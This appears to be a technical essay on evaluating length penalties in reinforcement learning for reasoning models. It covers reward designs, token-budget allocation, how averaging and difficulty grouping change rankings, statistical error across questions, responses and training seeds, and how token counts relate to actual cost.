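In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried penalty weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500, raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.3 shortened responses and raised accuracy to 86.5%. On the 2025 AIME, each increase lowered accuracy, from 24.9% at 0.2 to 23.1% at 0.5. A developer who tuned the weight on MATH-500 would therefore choose at least 0.3, even though 0.2 gave the highest accuracy on the AIME.

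The accuracy drop on the AIME is only about 9 responses out of 480. The same method scored 26.5% in the paper's main results, higher than at any of the three weights in the sweep, so something other than the choice among these weights changed accuracy by about as much as the drop.

Another of their experiments shows a larger effect. Their method multiplies the length penalty by a question's solve rate, the share of sampled responses that are correct. They also trained a version without this factor.

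| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.0%, 4,662 | 21.9%, 12,158 |
| Penalty scaled by solve rate | 86.2%, 3,248 | 26.5%, 9,616 |
| Same penalty on every question | 86.3%, 3,044 | 21.9%, 8,992 |

On MATH-500 the constant penalty looks slightly better, but on the AIME it lowers accuracy by 4.6 points while using 6% fewer tokens. Peng and colleagues conclude that it cuts off reasoning that hard problems need. But the model trained with it matched the untrained model's accuracy with 26% fewer tokens, so the penalty prevented an improvement that training could have brought. The constant penalty is also heavier overall than one scaled by the solve rate, which is never above 1, and a lower constant weight might have done as well. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that a uniform penalty on each reasoning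 step severely lowered accuracy on the AIME.

Length penalties sometimes reduce accuracy more on easy tests than on hard ones. Peng and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO and a linear length penalty. Accuracy on GSM8K, the easiest of their four tests, was 76.1%, compared with 85.1% when they trained without a penalty. The drop on the AIME was smaller, from 25.0% to 23.3%. In Arora and Zanette's sweep, the heaviest weight lowered accuracy by 11 points on GSM8K and about 2 on the AIME. To explain both patterns, we need to work out how much each reward penalizes a token on each kind of question.

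### Penalties that depend on the solve rate

ALP, the adaptive length penalty that Nohara and colleagues tested, comes from Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*. Their reward is:

R = C − w × L × max(p, 1/K)

Here K is the number of responses sampled for the question, and p is the question's solve rate. A question solved a quarter of the time therefore has a quarter of the full penalty per token.

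Under a 4,096-token cap, ALP cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response from 2,326 to 646 tokens on MATH-500 and from 3,906 to 2,254 on AIME problems, with no large loss of accuracy. Responses to both easy and hard problems got shorter, the easy ones by a larger percentage, although Xiang and colleagues describe this as moving tokens from easy problems to hard ones.

The solve-rate factor p may not have made the difference. Xiang and colleagues used a weight w of 0.0000001 per token, so a 10,000-token response loses at most 0.001 of reward. Suppose 15 of 16 responses are correct and lengths vary by about 2,000 tokens. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an extra 2,000 tokens lowers a correct response's advantage by less than 0.001. If all 16 are correct, the division cancels out both p and w, as it does the weight in other length penalties, and an extra 2,000 tokens lowers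 the advantage by 1. With standard GRPO advantages, ALP at this weight therefore penalizes length almost only when a question is always solved or never solved. A second run is consistent with this, since cutting the weight to a tenth made responses only 57% longer on MATH-500 and 9% longer on the AIME.

Other methods adjust the strength differently. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct responses by the solve rate raised to a chosen power. With a power of 2, a question solved half the time gets a quarter of the full penalty. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) rewards extra length on questions whose solve rate is below a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a question solved 20% of the time would get a length bonus of strength 0.3, and one solved 80% of the time would get a penalty of strength 0.8.

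*To Think or Not to Think* finds that response length mattered mainly on questions of intermediate difficulty for three Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, whereas these designs assume that extra length helps most on the hardest questions. Accuracy was low at every length on questions the model solved at most 25% of the time, and high at almost every length on those it solved more than 75% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct responses. The study compared responses to the same question, and some may have been long because they had already gone wrong. Still, the results give little reason to use more tokens on questions that a model almost never solves.

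### What a normalised penalty charges

A reward can also adapt to difficulty by comparing each response with others to the same question. In Arora and Zanette's reward, a correct response loses w times the sigmoid of z, its distance from the average correct length in standard deviations. The sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 at its centre, so near the average length each extra token costs:

w / (4 × s)

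where s is the standard deviation of correct response lengths on that question. With w = 0.2, extra tokens cost 0.1 of reward per 1,000 when s is 500 tokens, and 0.01 per 1,000 when s is 5,000. Since lengths usually vary more on hard questions, tokens are usually cheaper there. (These are rates for small changes. With s = 500, a full 1,000 extra tokens costs 0.076, because the sigmoid flattens.)

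The penalty per token also changes during training. If the spread in response lengths for an easy question, s, falls from 500 to 100 tokens, the penalty rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. This may help explain why Arora and Zanette's heaviest penalty setting shortened GSM8K responses to an average of only 106 tokens and reduced accuracy there so much.

The reward also does not penalize a policy's overall length. If every response to a question doubled in length, the average length and standard deviation would double too, and each response would receive the same reward as before. The weight controls only how strongly training favours the shorter responses in each group, so it is not an exchange rate between accuracy and tokens.

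The case for normalising is that hard questions naturally draw longer responses, so a fixed price per token takes more reward from them. *ERR+* (2026) makes this argument for a similar reward. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, object that normalising still penalises length too much on hard questions, because the gap in reward between short and long responses is as wide as on easy ones. Their alternative gives a correct response:

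R = 1 + a / L^g

With a = 4 and g = 0.5, a 300-token response earns 0.068 more than a 600-token one, but a 7,000-token response earns only 0.008 more than a 10,000-token one. Under Arora and Zanette's reward, the two gaps would be equal if the responses had the same positions within their groups.

Ling and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each reward and averaged three runs. The model trained with their reward gave more accurate and shorter responses on all three tests. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 55.7% with 9,056 tokens, compared with 48.7% and 9,721 tokens for the other model. But they trained only on GSM8K questions and cut responses off at 2,000 tokens, so the penalty never acted on responses of 7,000 to 10,000 tokens, and something else must explain the lead on the AIME. They also report only one setting of each reward, so a different weight might have narrowed the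 gap.

### Spending a fixed total budget

A company with a fixed number of tokens for all its questions faces a different problem. If A_i(t) is the chance of answering question i correctly with t tokens, it wants to maximise the sum of A_i(t_i) while keeping the sum of t_i within the budget. At the best allocation, the last token adds the same amount to every question that receives any:

A_i′(t_i) = λ

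If one more token would add more to question 1 than to question 2, moving a token from question 2 to question 1 would raise the total. Economists call λ the shadow price of the budget.

Suppose the company has 6,000 tokens for three questions, with these invented chances of success:

| Question | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85% | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| Middling | 20% | 45% | 65% | 75% |
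| Very hard | 0% | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Giving each of the three questions 2,000 tokens results in an average accuracy of 45.7%. Giving 2,000 to the easy question, 4,000 to the medium one and none to the very hard one raises the average to 55.7%.

Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, built a system on this rule. A small language model predicts how many tokens each question needs before further tokens start to improve the chance of a correct answer. The system then searches for the λ at which the allocations add up to the budget, and gives no tokens to questions whose expected gain is less than λ times the tokens they would use. On 500 mostly easy mathematics questions with an average budget of 256 tokens, the system scored 33.0%, compared with 9.0% when every question got an equal share. At 2,048 tokens both methods scored 49.0%, because most questions the model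 could solve already had enough tokens.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to the number of responses in a majority vote. Easy questions get one response, hopeless ones get few, and questions on which more votes help get the most. With an average budget of three responses on MATH problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 57.5%, compared with 51.7% when every question got the same number. However, that fixed policy used only two responses per question because three was not a permitted setting. A random allocation averaging 2.98 responses scored 53.4%, so the gain from choosing which questions get more responses is closer to four points than six.

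A training reward with a fixed penalty per token, such as C − w × L / M, has the same aim as these allocators. A longer response still earns a higher expected reward when it raises the chance of success by more than the added penalty, so the best length can differ between easy and hard questions. If the model cannot solve a question, the best response is a short one. The common complaint that a fixed penalty ignores difficulty is therefore only partly right, although the distortions from GRPO's division can keep a policy from learning these lengths.

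A flat penalty per token is the right aim when every correct answer is worth the same and all tokens come from one budget. If correct answers differ in value, the penalty on each question should be λ divided by the value of a correct answer. A penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens on one question and 0.01 on another suits a user who values a correct answer to the second ten times as much. Normalised penalties depend on how much lengths vary, so any match with such preferences would be a coincidence.

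A better reason to penalize tokens less on hard questions during training is that it leaves the model room to explore. A model that stops early on every question it cannot yet solve will rarely find the correct responses it could learn from. In a finished product, the same leniency wastes tokens on failed attempts, so a developer might reasonably relax the penalty on hard questions in training but not when serving users.

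Arora and Zanette's results show that a normalised penalty can be far from equalising marginal gains across tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, raising the weight from 0 to 0.2 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 4.7 points and saved 1,097 tokens per question, a loss of 4.3 points per 1,000 tokens saved. On the AIME, it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and saved 2,516 tokens, a loss of about 0.2 points per 1,000. The AIME loss is very uncertain, but even a true loss of 3 points would be only 1.2 points per 1,000. A company that valued all correct answers equally would want to save fewer tokens on the easy GSM8K questions and more on the hard AIME ones.

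### How averaging decides the winner

Even when two policies are equally accurate, the choice of average can decide which one appears to save more tokens. Take an invented baseline and two policies, X and Y, that match its accuracy:

| Policy | Easy tasks (tokens) | Hard tasks (tokens) | Saving in total tokens | Average percentage saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 10,000 | – | – |
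| X | 500 | 9,000 | 14% | 30% |
| Y | 1,000 | 7,000 | 27% | 15% |

With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, Y saves more tokens in total, 3,000 of every 11,000 compared with 1,500 for X. But X has the higher average percentage saving. It saves 50% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, an average of 30%, while Y saves 0% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, an average of 15%. The rankings differ because the baseline uses ten times as many tokens on a hard task as on an easy one, so hard tasks have ten times the influence on the total but only equal influence on the average percentage.

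Someone who pays by the token should use the total, calculated for their own mix of tasks. X saves 500 tokens on each easy task and 1,000 on each hard one, while Y saves none on easy tasks and 3,000 on each hard one, so X saves more when fewer than 20% of tasks are hard. The average percentage is useful for judging whether a method shortens responses across many kinds of task, but it doesn't measure how much anyone's bill would fall.

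The same reversal occurs in Peng and colleagues' main results. They compared the linear penalty with ThinkPrune, which sets a length limit during training, on GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC and the AIME. The table gives the token savings relative to the untrained model, calculated from their token counts under three ways of averaging.

| Average | ThinkPrune | Linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, with each test counted equally | 31% | 28% |
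| Average of the four percentages | 31% | 40% |
| All questions pooled | 31% | 50% |

ThinkPrune saves about the same share of tokens on every test, so its overall saving hardly depends on how the tests are weighted. The linear penalty's overall saving depends on the weighting much more, because it saves 75% on GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, and 16% on the AIME, which has 30. Weighting also affects overall accuracy. When a paper averages the accuracies of these tests with equal weight, one AIME problem counts as much as 44 GSM8K questions. A method that gains accuracy on the AIME but loses it on GSM8K will look better under that average than it would to someone whose questions resemble the pooled set.

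### Defining difficulty

Reporting results for easy and hard questions separately avoids some of these problems if the groups are the same for every policy. In *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025) define a question's difficulty for one model as that model's error rate on the question, and they also average this rate over a pool of models.

A model's own error rate is useful for deciding where that model should think longer. It is a poor basis for comparing policies, because the groups change with the policy. Suppose "hard" means solved less than half the time, and a new policy is better than an old one on one question and equal on the other three:

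| Question | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% |
| Average on its own easy questions | 75% | 70% |
| Average on its own hard questions | 25% | 10% |

The new policy looks worse in both groups because question 3 moved from the hard group to the easy group. It had the best result of the old policy's hard questions and now has one of the weakest results of the new policy's easy ones.

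Xiang and colleagues ranked questions by each model's own solve rate, so the hardest and easiest questions may differ between models. They then divided each model's average tokens on the hardest 30% of questions by its average on the easiest 30%. ALP had the highest ratio, 5.35, compared with 4.57 for a published policy trained with Arora and Zanette's reward and 2.41 for the model ALP started from. The 4,096-token cap limits the ratio for wordy models, since a model that averages 1,600 tokens on easy questions cannot exceed 2.56.

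Grouping questions by a reference model's error rate keeps the groups fixed, but the groups then reflect that model's strengths. Chance can also distort the measured change in accuracy if the reference is the model before training. Suppose its true solve rate on a question is 50% and the evaluator samples four responses. There is a 31% chance that at most one is correct, which would make the question look hard. Even if training changed nothing, a fresh sample will average 50%, so accuracy will seem to have improved.

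*To Think or Not to Think* grouped questions by how often the starting model solved them. It found that training for shorter responses tended to raise accuracy on questions the model had solved 25% to 50% of the time and slightly lower it on the easiest ones. Chance would produce some of this pattern if the same responses were used both to group the questions and to measure starting accuracy. An evaluator can avoid this by using one set of responses to group the questions and another to measure accuracy. Using a pool of several models to group the questions also helps, as long as the pool includes none of the policies being compared.

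The third option is to generate problems of a controlled size, such as sums with more and more numbers. Size does not depend on any model, but larger problems are not always harder. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen models on chains of logical deductions with up to 128 steps. Most stayed at or near perfect accuracy through 64 steps, and all five models without long reasoning were still perfect at 128. One reasoning model with 8 billion parameters fell to 70%. For most of these models, grouping the questions by chain length would not separate easy questions from hard ones.

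### Accuracy and length as problems grow

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how accuracy and response length change with problem size. They tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all of which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, on four tasks:

- adding a list of numbers
- checking whether brackets match
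- deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones
- finding the item at a given position in a list

They generated 100 problems at each of 12 sizes, from 2 to 500 items, and let the models write up to 75,000 tokens. They describe accuracy at size n with an exponential decline:

p(n) = p_∞ + (p_0 − p_∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p_0 is accuracy on the smallest possible problem, p_∞ is the level accuracy approaches on very large problems, and ν sets how slowly accuracy declines. If p_0 is 1 and p_∞ is 0, accuracy falls to 37% when n equals ν.

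Their statistical model is hierarchical, so it estimates a separate ν for each language model and assumes these values roughly follow a common trend with model size. It is also Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a range of plausible values. On addition, ν rose from about 26 for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. With the simplified values above, these would give 2% and 76% accuracy on a sum of 100 numbers. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6.

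They fitted a power law to the lengths of correct responses only, with average length proportional to n^α. When models looked up an item in a list, α was between 0.52 and 0.57, so doubling the list made correct responses 43% to 48% longer. Larger models did not write systematically shorter correct responses on any of the tasks. Arora and Zanette had remarked that larger models seem to use tokens more efficiently, because their 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on MATH-500 than their smaller one while using fewer tokens. Their averages include wrong responses, which are often long, so both findings can be true.

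When only correct responses are counted, the sample shrinks and may become unusual as problems grow, and on the two tasks with yes-or-no answers it includes some lucky guesses. Laber and colleagues also modelled accuracy and length separately and did not vary the length penalty, so they did not measure a trade-off between the two. Fitting the same curves to policies trained with different penalty weights would show whether a heavier penalty shortens responses equally at every problem size or mainly makes accuracy decline at smaller sizes.

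### A frontier for each level of difficulty

An evaluator comparing reward weightings should fix the difficulty bands before looking at the trained policies, then plot a separate accuracy-length frontier for each band. At least one band should contain questions the models solve only sometimes, because policies don't differ in accuracy on questions that they all always solve or all always fail.

If one policy is at least as accurate and as short as another in every band, it stays ahead for any mix of questions. Otherwise, the evaluator can calculate accuracy and average length for any mix by weighting each band by its share of the questions. Consider two invented policies:

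| Policy | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty | 92%, 800 tokens | 30%, 6,000 tokens |
| Light penalty | 93%, 3,000 tokens | 42%, 10,000 tokens |

For a user who values 1,000 tokens as much as one point of accuracy, the heavy penalty is 1.2 points better on easy questions and the light penalty is 8 points better on hard ones. The light penalty wins overall if more than 13% of questions are hard. If 1,000 tokens are worth two points, the break-even share rises to 46%. These break-even shares are more informative than an average over one arbitrary mix of questions. A ranking that reverses between 10% and 15% hard questions should not be the basis for a general claim.

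Xiang and colleagues tested this by mixing MATH-500 and AIME problems. As the share of AIME problems rose from 0% to 60%, ALP's accuracy fell from 89% to 52% and its average length grew from about 500 to 2,200 tokens. The paper also reports ALP's results on each test separately, 80% with 646 tokens on MATH-500 and 24% with 2,254 on AIME, which would imply about 46% and 1,600 tokens for the 60% AIME mix. These separate results appear to come from a different training run, and the mixed sets contained only 100 questions, so an evaluator should calculate every mix from one policy's responses to the same questions.

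Systems that share one budget among questions must be rerun for each mix of easy and hard questions, because the tokens a question receives depend on the other questions. Wan and colleagues tested TALE-EP, which uses a stronger model to estimate how many tokens each question needs and divides the budget in proportion. With an average of 1,024 tokens per question, TALE-EP scored 9.2% on a mostly hard set, compared with 6.8% for equal shares and 8.2% for Wan and colleagues' own system. The order of TALE-EP and equal shares reversed on a mostly easy set, where TALE-EP scored 22.4% and equal shares scored 45.6%.

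## How large must a difference be before it counts?

On a 30-question test such as the AIME, a gap of less than about 5 percentage points between two policies is usually too small to count, even with 16 responses per question. Measured accuracy varies by chance with the questions in the test, the responses the model generates, and the training run that produced the policy. Reporting the best of several penalty weights or checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) adds another error, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

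### Questions and responses

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average. About 95% of the time, the measured average is within two standard errors of the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions and splits the error into two parts. With n questions and K responses to each:

SE = √((V_q + V_r / K) / n)

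V_q is the variance of solve rates between questions, and V_r is the average variance between responses to the same question.

Suppose a policy answers 55% of 30 questions correctly, with one response to each. The variance between questions (V_q) and the variance between responses to the same question (V_r) add up to 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, so the standard error is √(0.2475 / 30), or 9.1 percentage points. If solve rates have a standard deviation of 0.4 across questions, V_q is 0.16 and V_r is the remaining 0.0875. Sampling 16 responses per question divides V_r's contribution by 16, but the standard error falls only to 7.4 points. Even unlimited responses would leave it at 7.3, because the test has only 30 questions.

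Treating the 480 responses as 480 separate questions would give a standard error of 2.3 points, less than a third of the correct figure. The standard error is also too small when related questions are treated as independent. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

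The formula also works for response length. Suppose responses average 10,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 5,000 between questions and 3,000 between responses to the same question. With 30 questions and 16 responses to each, the standard error of the average length is about 920 tokens.

### Comparing policies on the same questions

Questions that are hard for one policy are usually hard for another, so much of the error from the choice of questions cancels when both take the same test. To use this, the evaluator subtracts one policy's accuracy from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error of those differences. If each question is equally hard for both policies, only the response part remains:

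√(2 × 0.0875 / (16 × 30)) = 1.9 points

Treating the two results as independent would give 10.5 points. Even with the smaller error, a gap of 3 points is only 1.6 standard errors, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 12% of the time. Several of GDPO's leads over GRPO on the AIME are about 3 points.

The figure of 1.9 is also a best case. If the gap between the policies varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 2.6 points, and extra responses cannot bring it below 1.8.

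Differences in length are easier to establish. In the example above, the standard error of a paired difference in length could be as low as 190 tokens, so 30 questions are enough to confirm a reduction of 1,000 tokens. A claim that a penalty shortens responses "without losing accuracy" may therefore combine a clear result for length with an unclear one for accuracy. With a standard error of 1.9 points, a measured change of zero is compatible with a true loss of up to 3.7 points.

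In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) reports that a significant gap on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming questions, is about 11 points with one response per question and no pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and many responses. Across many tests, Wang finds that variation between responses usually adds more to the error of a paired difference than variation between questions, so sampling more responses is often worthwhile. With one response per question, the standard error of a paired difference is typically about the same as that of a single model's accuracy. On the 30-question test, this standard error would be 9.1 points, and a gap would have to be about 18 points to be significant. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates paired and grouped errors from evaluation results.

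### Testing the same model again

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with 20 random seeds each. Each seed, a number that starts a program's random choices, gave a new set of responses from the same model. Accuracy varied by up to 15 points on the 2024 AIME and up to 13 on the AMC. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but a standard deviation cannot exceed 9.1 points with 30 questions and independent responses, so the larger figures are probably gaps between the highest and lowest runs. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports standard deviations of 6 to 8 points over four rounds of the 2024 AIME, and less than 0.6 points on MATH.

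Accuracy also depends on sampling settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that it changed by up to 15 points with temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and by up to 8 points with top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens. Running one small model on five computer clusters produced differences of up to 8 points on the AIME, but chance alone would probably produce a range of about 4 points among five averages of ten runs.

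Hochlehnert and colleagues compiled published evaluations that used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and between 1 and 64 responses per question. They recommend using at least ten seeds for small tests, tuning the temperature to each model, and setting the token limit high enough to avoid cutting off responses. However, studying token budgets requires deliberately setting lower limits.

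When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models under standard conditions, many reported gains disappeared. The developers of Open-RS, a set of small models trained by reinforcement learning, had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points, but the retest found no significant improvement over the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested two models trained to control their length. On the 2024 AIME, L1-Max scored 27.7% and L1-Exact 24.4%, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. With ten runs of each model, the part of the standard error that comes from sampling responses is about 2 points for either gap. L1-Max's deficit of 1 point is well within that, while L1-Exact's deficit of 4.3 points is probably real, at least on these 30 questions.

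Accuracy can vary between runs even when a model always chooses the most likely token. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by running the same models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. These changes can alter the order in which numbers are added, which affects rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and with it the rest of the chain of thought. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 9.2 percentage points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with 32-bit numbers.

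Yuan and colleagues warn that response length can differ by up to 9,000 tokens between systems, which matters for research on shortening responses. That figure is the average standard deviation for a single question. If the changes on different questions are independent, the average over 30 questions would vary by about 1,700 tokens, still more than the savings some methods report. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several responses at random and reporting average accuracy and average length, with error bars for both. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that most commercial providers do not let users fix the seed, so repeated runs are also the practical choice for their models.

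### Training the model again

More test responses give a better measurement of one policy, but they do not show whether another training run with the same penalty weight would produce a similar policy. Checking this requires repeating the training with a different seed, which changes the random choices made during training.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new training method with GRPO over three training seeds. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on AIME problems and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

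| Training seed | New method, 1 attempt | GRPO, 1 attempt | New method, 256 attempts | GRPO, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3% | 8.4% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| 42 | 8.6% | 7.6% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| 123 | 8.2% | 8.7% | 46.7% | 44.4% |

The main experiment used seed 42, the only one of the three seeds on which the new method was more accurate with a single attempt. The method's lead with 256 attempts is much more believable because it holds for all three.

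Other estimates of training variation differ widely. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a standard deviation between seeds of 0.4 to 0.6 points, averaged over six mathematics tests. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of programming, reports at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues ran one recipe three times and gave its estimated final accuracy a margin of error of 2 points. But three runs are too few to measure spread precisely. If they show a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.

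Variation between training runs can be larger than the effect under study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times with identical settings. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe, and repeating the run invalidated five conclusions already in the draft. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), changing the seed moved the main score by 1.3 to 2.8 points, more than changing a reward weight from 0 to 0.5 did. According to the training logs, normalisation had almost entirely cancelled the weight.

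Length sometimes varies more than accuracy between runs. In the fine-tuning study, average reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. But *QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on shortening responses by choosing which ones to train on, reports an accuracy of 68.7% ± 0.5 and a length of 9,256 ± 1,076 tokens over three seeds. With that much variation, the difference in length between two single runs has a standard error of about 16%, so a 10% saving could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues also found that GFPO, the length-control method that Nohara and colleagues could not reproduce, made responses longer.

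Training variation adds to the error from testing. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, the best-case standard error for the gap between two policies rises from 1.9 to 2.4 points, and the gap has to be nearly 5 points to be significant. With three training runs of each policy, all tested in the same way, the standard error falls to 1.4. Repeating a sweep of penalty weights may take too much compute, since a single run in Khatri and colleagues' study could take 16,000 processor-hours. Repeating the runs at one or two weights would still give a rough idea of the variation at the others.

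### The best of many settings

Luck can make a policy look more accurate or briefer than it is, which makes its measured point more likely to land on the Pareto frontier. A frontier built from the best measured points is therefore too optimistic on average. The accuracy peaks that Guan and colleagues found within chains of thought were probably too high for the same reason.

Trying more settings makes this worse. Suppose a method's true accuracy is 55% at every penalty weight, and variation in responses and training adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 points to each measurement. The table shows the average measured accuracy of the highest-scoring weight.

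| Penalty weights tried | Best measured accuracy, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% |
| 3 | 56.7% |
| 5 | 57.3% |
| 10 | 58.1% |
| 20 | 58.7% |

A researcher who tries 20 weights for a new method and one for the baseline will, on average, find a lead of 3.7 points where none exists. Trying the same number of settings for each method makes the comparison fairer, though the method with noisier results still has an advantage.

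The standard remedy is to choose the weight using one set of questions, such as the 2024 AIME, and report its accuracy and length on another, such as the 2025 AIME. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the model STILL-3, it led its starting model by 6.0 points on the 2024 problems but only 1.7 on the 2025 ones. Such a drop could come from choosing the version that did best on the 2024 problems or from training on similar problems.

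Testing on new questions measures the chosen policy fairly, but not the penalty weight it was trained with. A policy from an unusually good training run will do well on new questions too, even though other runs with the same weight may do worse. That is enough for someone who only wants to use the policy, but a developer who wants to recommend the weight to others has to train again with new seeds after choosing it.

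To see how uncertain the frontier is, an evaluator can resample the test by question. Each resample draws 30 questions at random from the 30 in the test, allowing repeats, and the evaluator recalculates every policy's accuracy and length. After thousands of draws, the evaluator can report how often each policy was on the frontier. Each draw must include all the responses to a chosen question from every policy, because hard questions tend to lower accuracy and increase length together. Resampling alone does not remove the optimism, since each draw still favors policies that happened to do well on its questions. But each draw leaves out about 11 of the 30 questions, and the evaluator can use those to score the policies that the draw selected.

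### Two examples of reporting

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjusted the weights on accuracy, brevity and clarity during training. With the REINFORCE training algorithm, runs with identical settings learned at very different speeds, so they ran each baseline and their own method three times and reported the fastest run to converge for each.

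Lu and colleagues state their selection rule openly and apply it to every method, which makes the comparison fairer. But the results describe fast runs instead of typical ones, and a method whose runs vary more gains more from the selection. The paper also compares how many steps each method needs, so the rule selects runs by one of the outcomes being compared. With REINFORCE and the weights that favoured accuracy, their method led the baseline by 80.5% to 78.9%. Reporting all three runs would have shown whether this 1.6-point lead is larger than the usual difference between runs, without any extra training. They also built their frontiers from checkpoints saved during training, which is another way chance could affect the result.

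In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) applied a penalty during generation, not training, to make compressed models less likely to write words such as "Wait". For each model, they report the result at the best penalty strength, followed by the standard deviation across all the strengths they tried. One compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model, for instance, gained 6.2 ± 1.7 points of accuracy with 28.0% ± 7.5 fewer tokens.

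Reporting the standard deviation across strengths alongside the best result shows how much the choice of strength matters. But readers could easily mistake the number after the ± for a standard error. It does not measure uncertainty about the questions, and it would be small if every strength benefited from the same easy test. The best of five values is typically a little more than one standard deviation above their average. So if Lotfi and colleagues tried about five strengths and picked the most accurate, the average gain for this model would be around 4 points. For a compressed 7-billion-parameter model with a reported gain of 0.2 ± 1.4, the same calculation gives an average loss of about 1.4 points.

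## What does a token count leave out of the cost?

A token count leaves out the price of each token, the computation and memory used to produce it, and the time the user waits. These omissions matter least when an evaluator compares policies trained from one base model and run on the same hardware. Such policies have the same size and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so these quantities are about the same per token. Comparing different models requires a different unit, and the choice of unit can reverse the result.

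Suppose two hypothetical models answer a question equally well. The first uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token. The second is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, here 3 billion out of 30 billion. A standard rough estimate of the computation is two operations per active parameter per token.

| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
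| Tokens | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Computation (trillion operations) | 162 | 72 |
| Price, at $2.00 and $0.60 per million tokens | 0.60 cents | 0.72 cents |
| Time, at 20 and 8 milliseconds per token | 60 seconds | 96 seconds |

The second model does less than half the computation but uses more tokens, money and time.

### List prices and actual bills

Most providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it generates:

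cost = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this formula to compare eight models on twelve tasks. In 32% of comparisons between two models on a task, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its total bill was 38% higher.

One AIME problem from the paper's first version, which covered nine tasks, shows how this happens. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both answered correctly. GPT-5.2 generated 1,023 tokens at $14 per million, costing 1.4 cents, and Gemini generated 12,335 tokens at $3 per million, costing 3.7 cents. At these output prices, Gemini is cheaper only if it generates less than 4.7 times as many tokens as GPT-5.2. When Chen and colleagues excluded thinking tokens from the cost, the average number of reversals per task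 fell from 6.1 to 1.8, out of 28 pairs.

The frequency of reversals depends on how the evaluator configures the models. In the paper's first version, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that ran without extended thinking, and it accounts for 25 of the 55 reversals, according to the table of costs. Excluding Haiku lowers the reversal rate from 21.8% to 15.9%. In the largest reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku despite having a lower list price.

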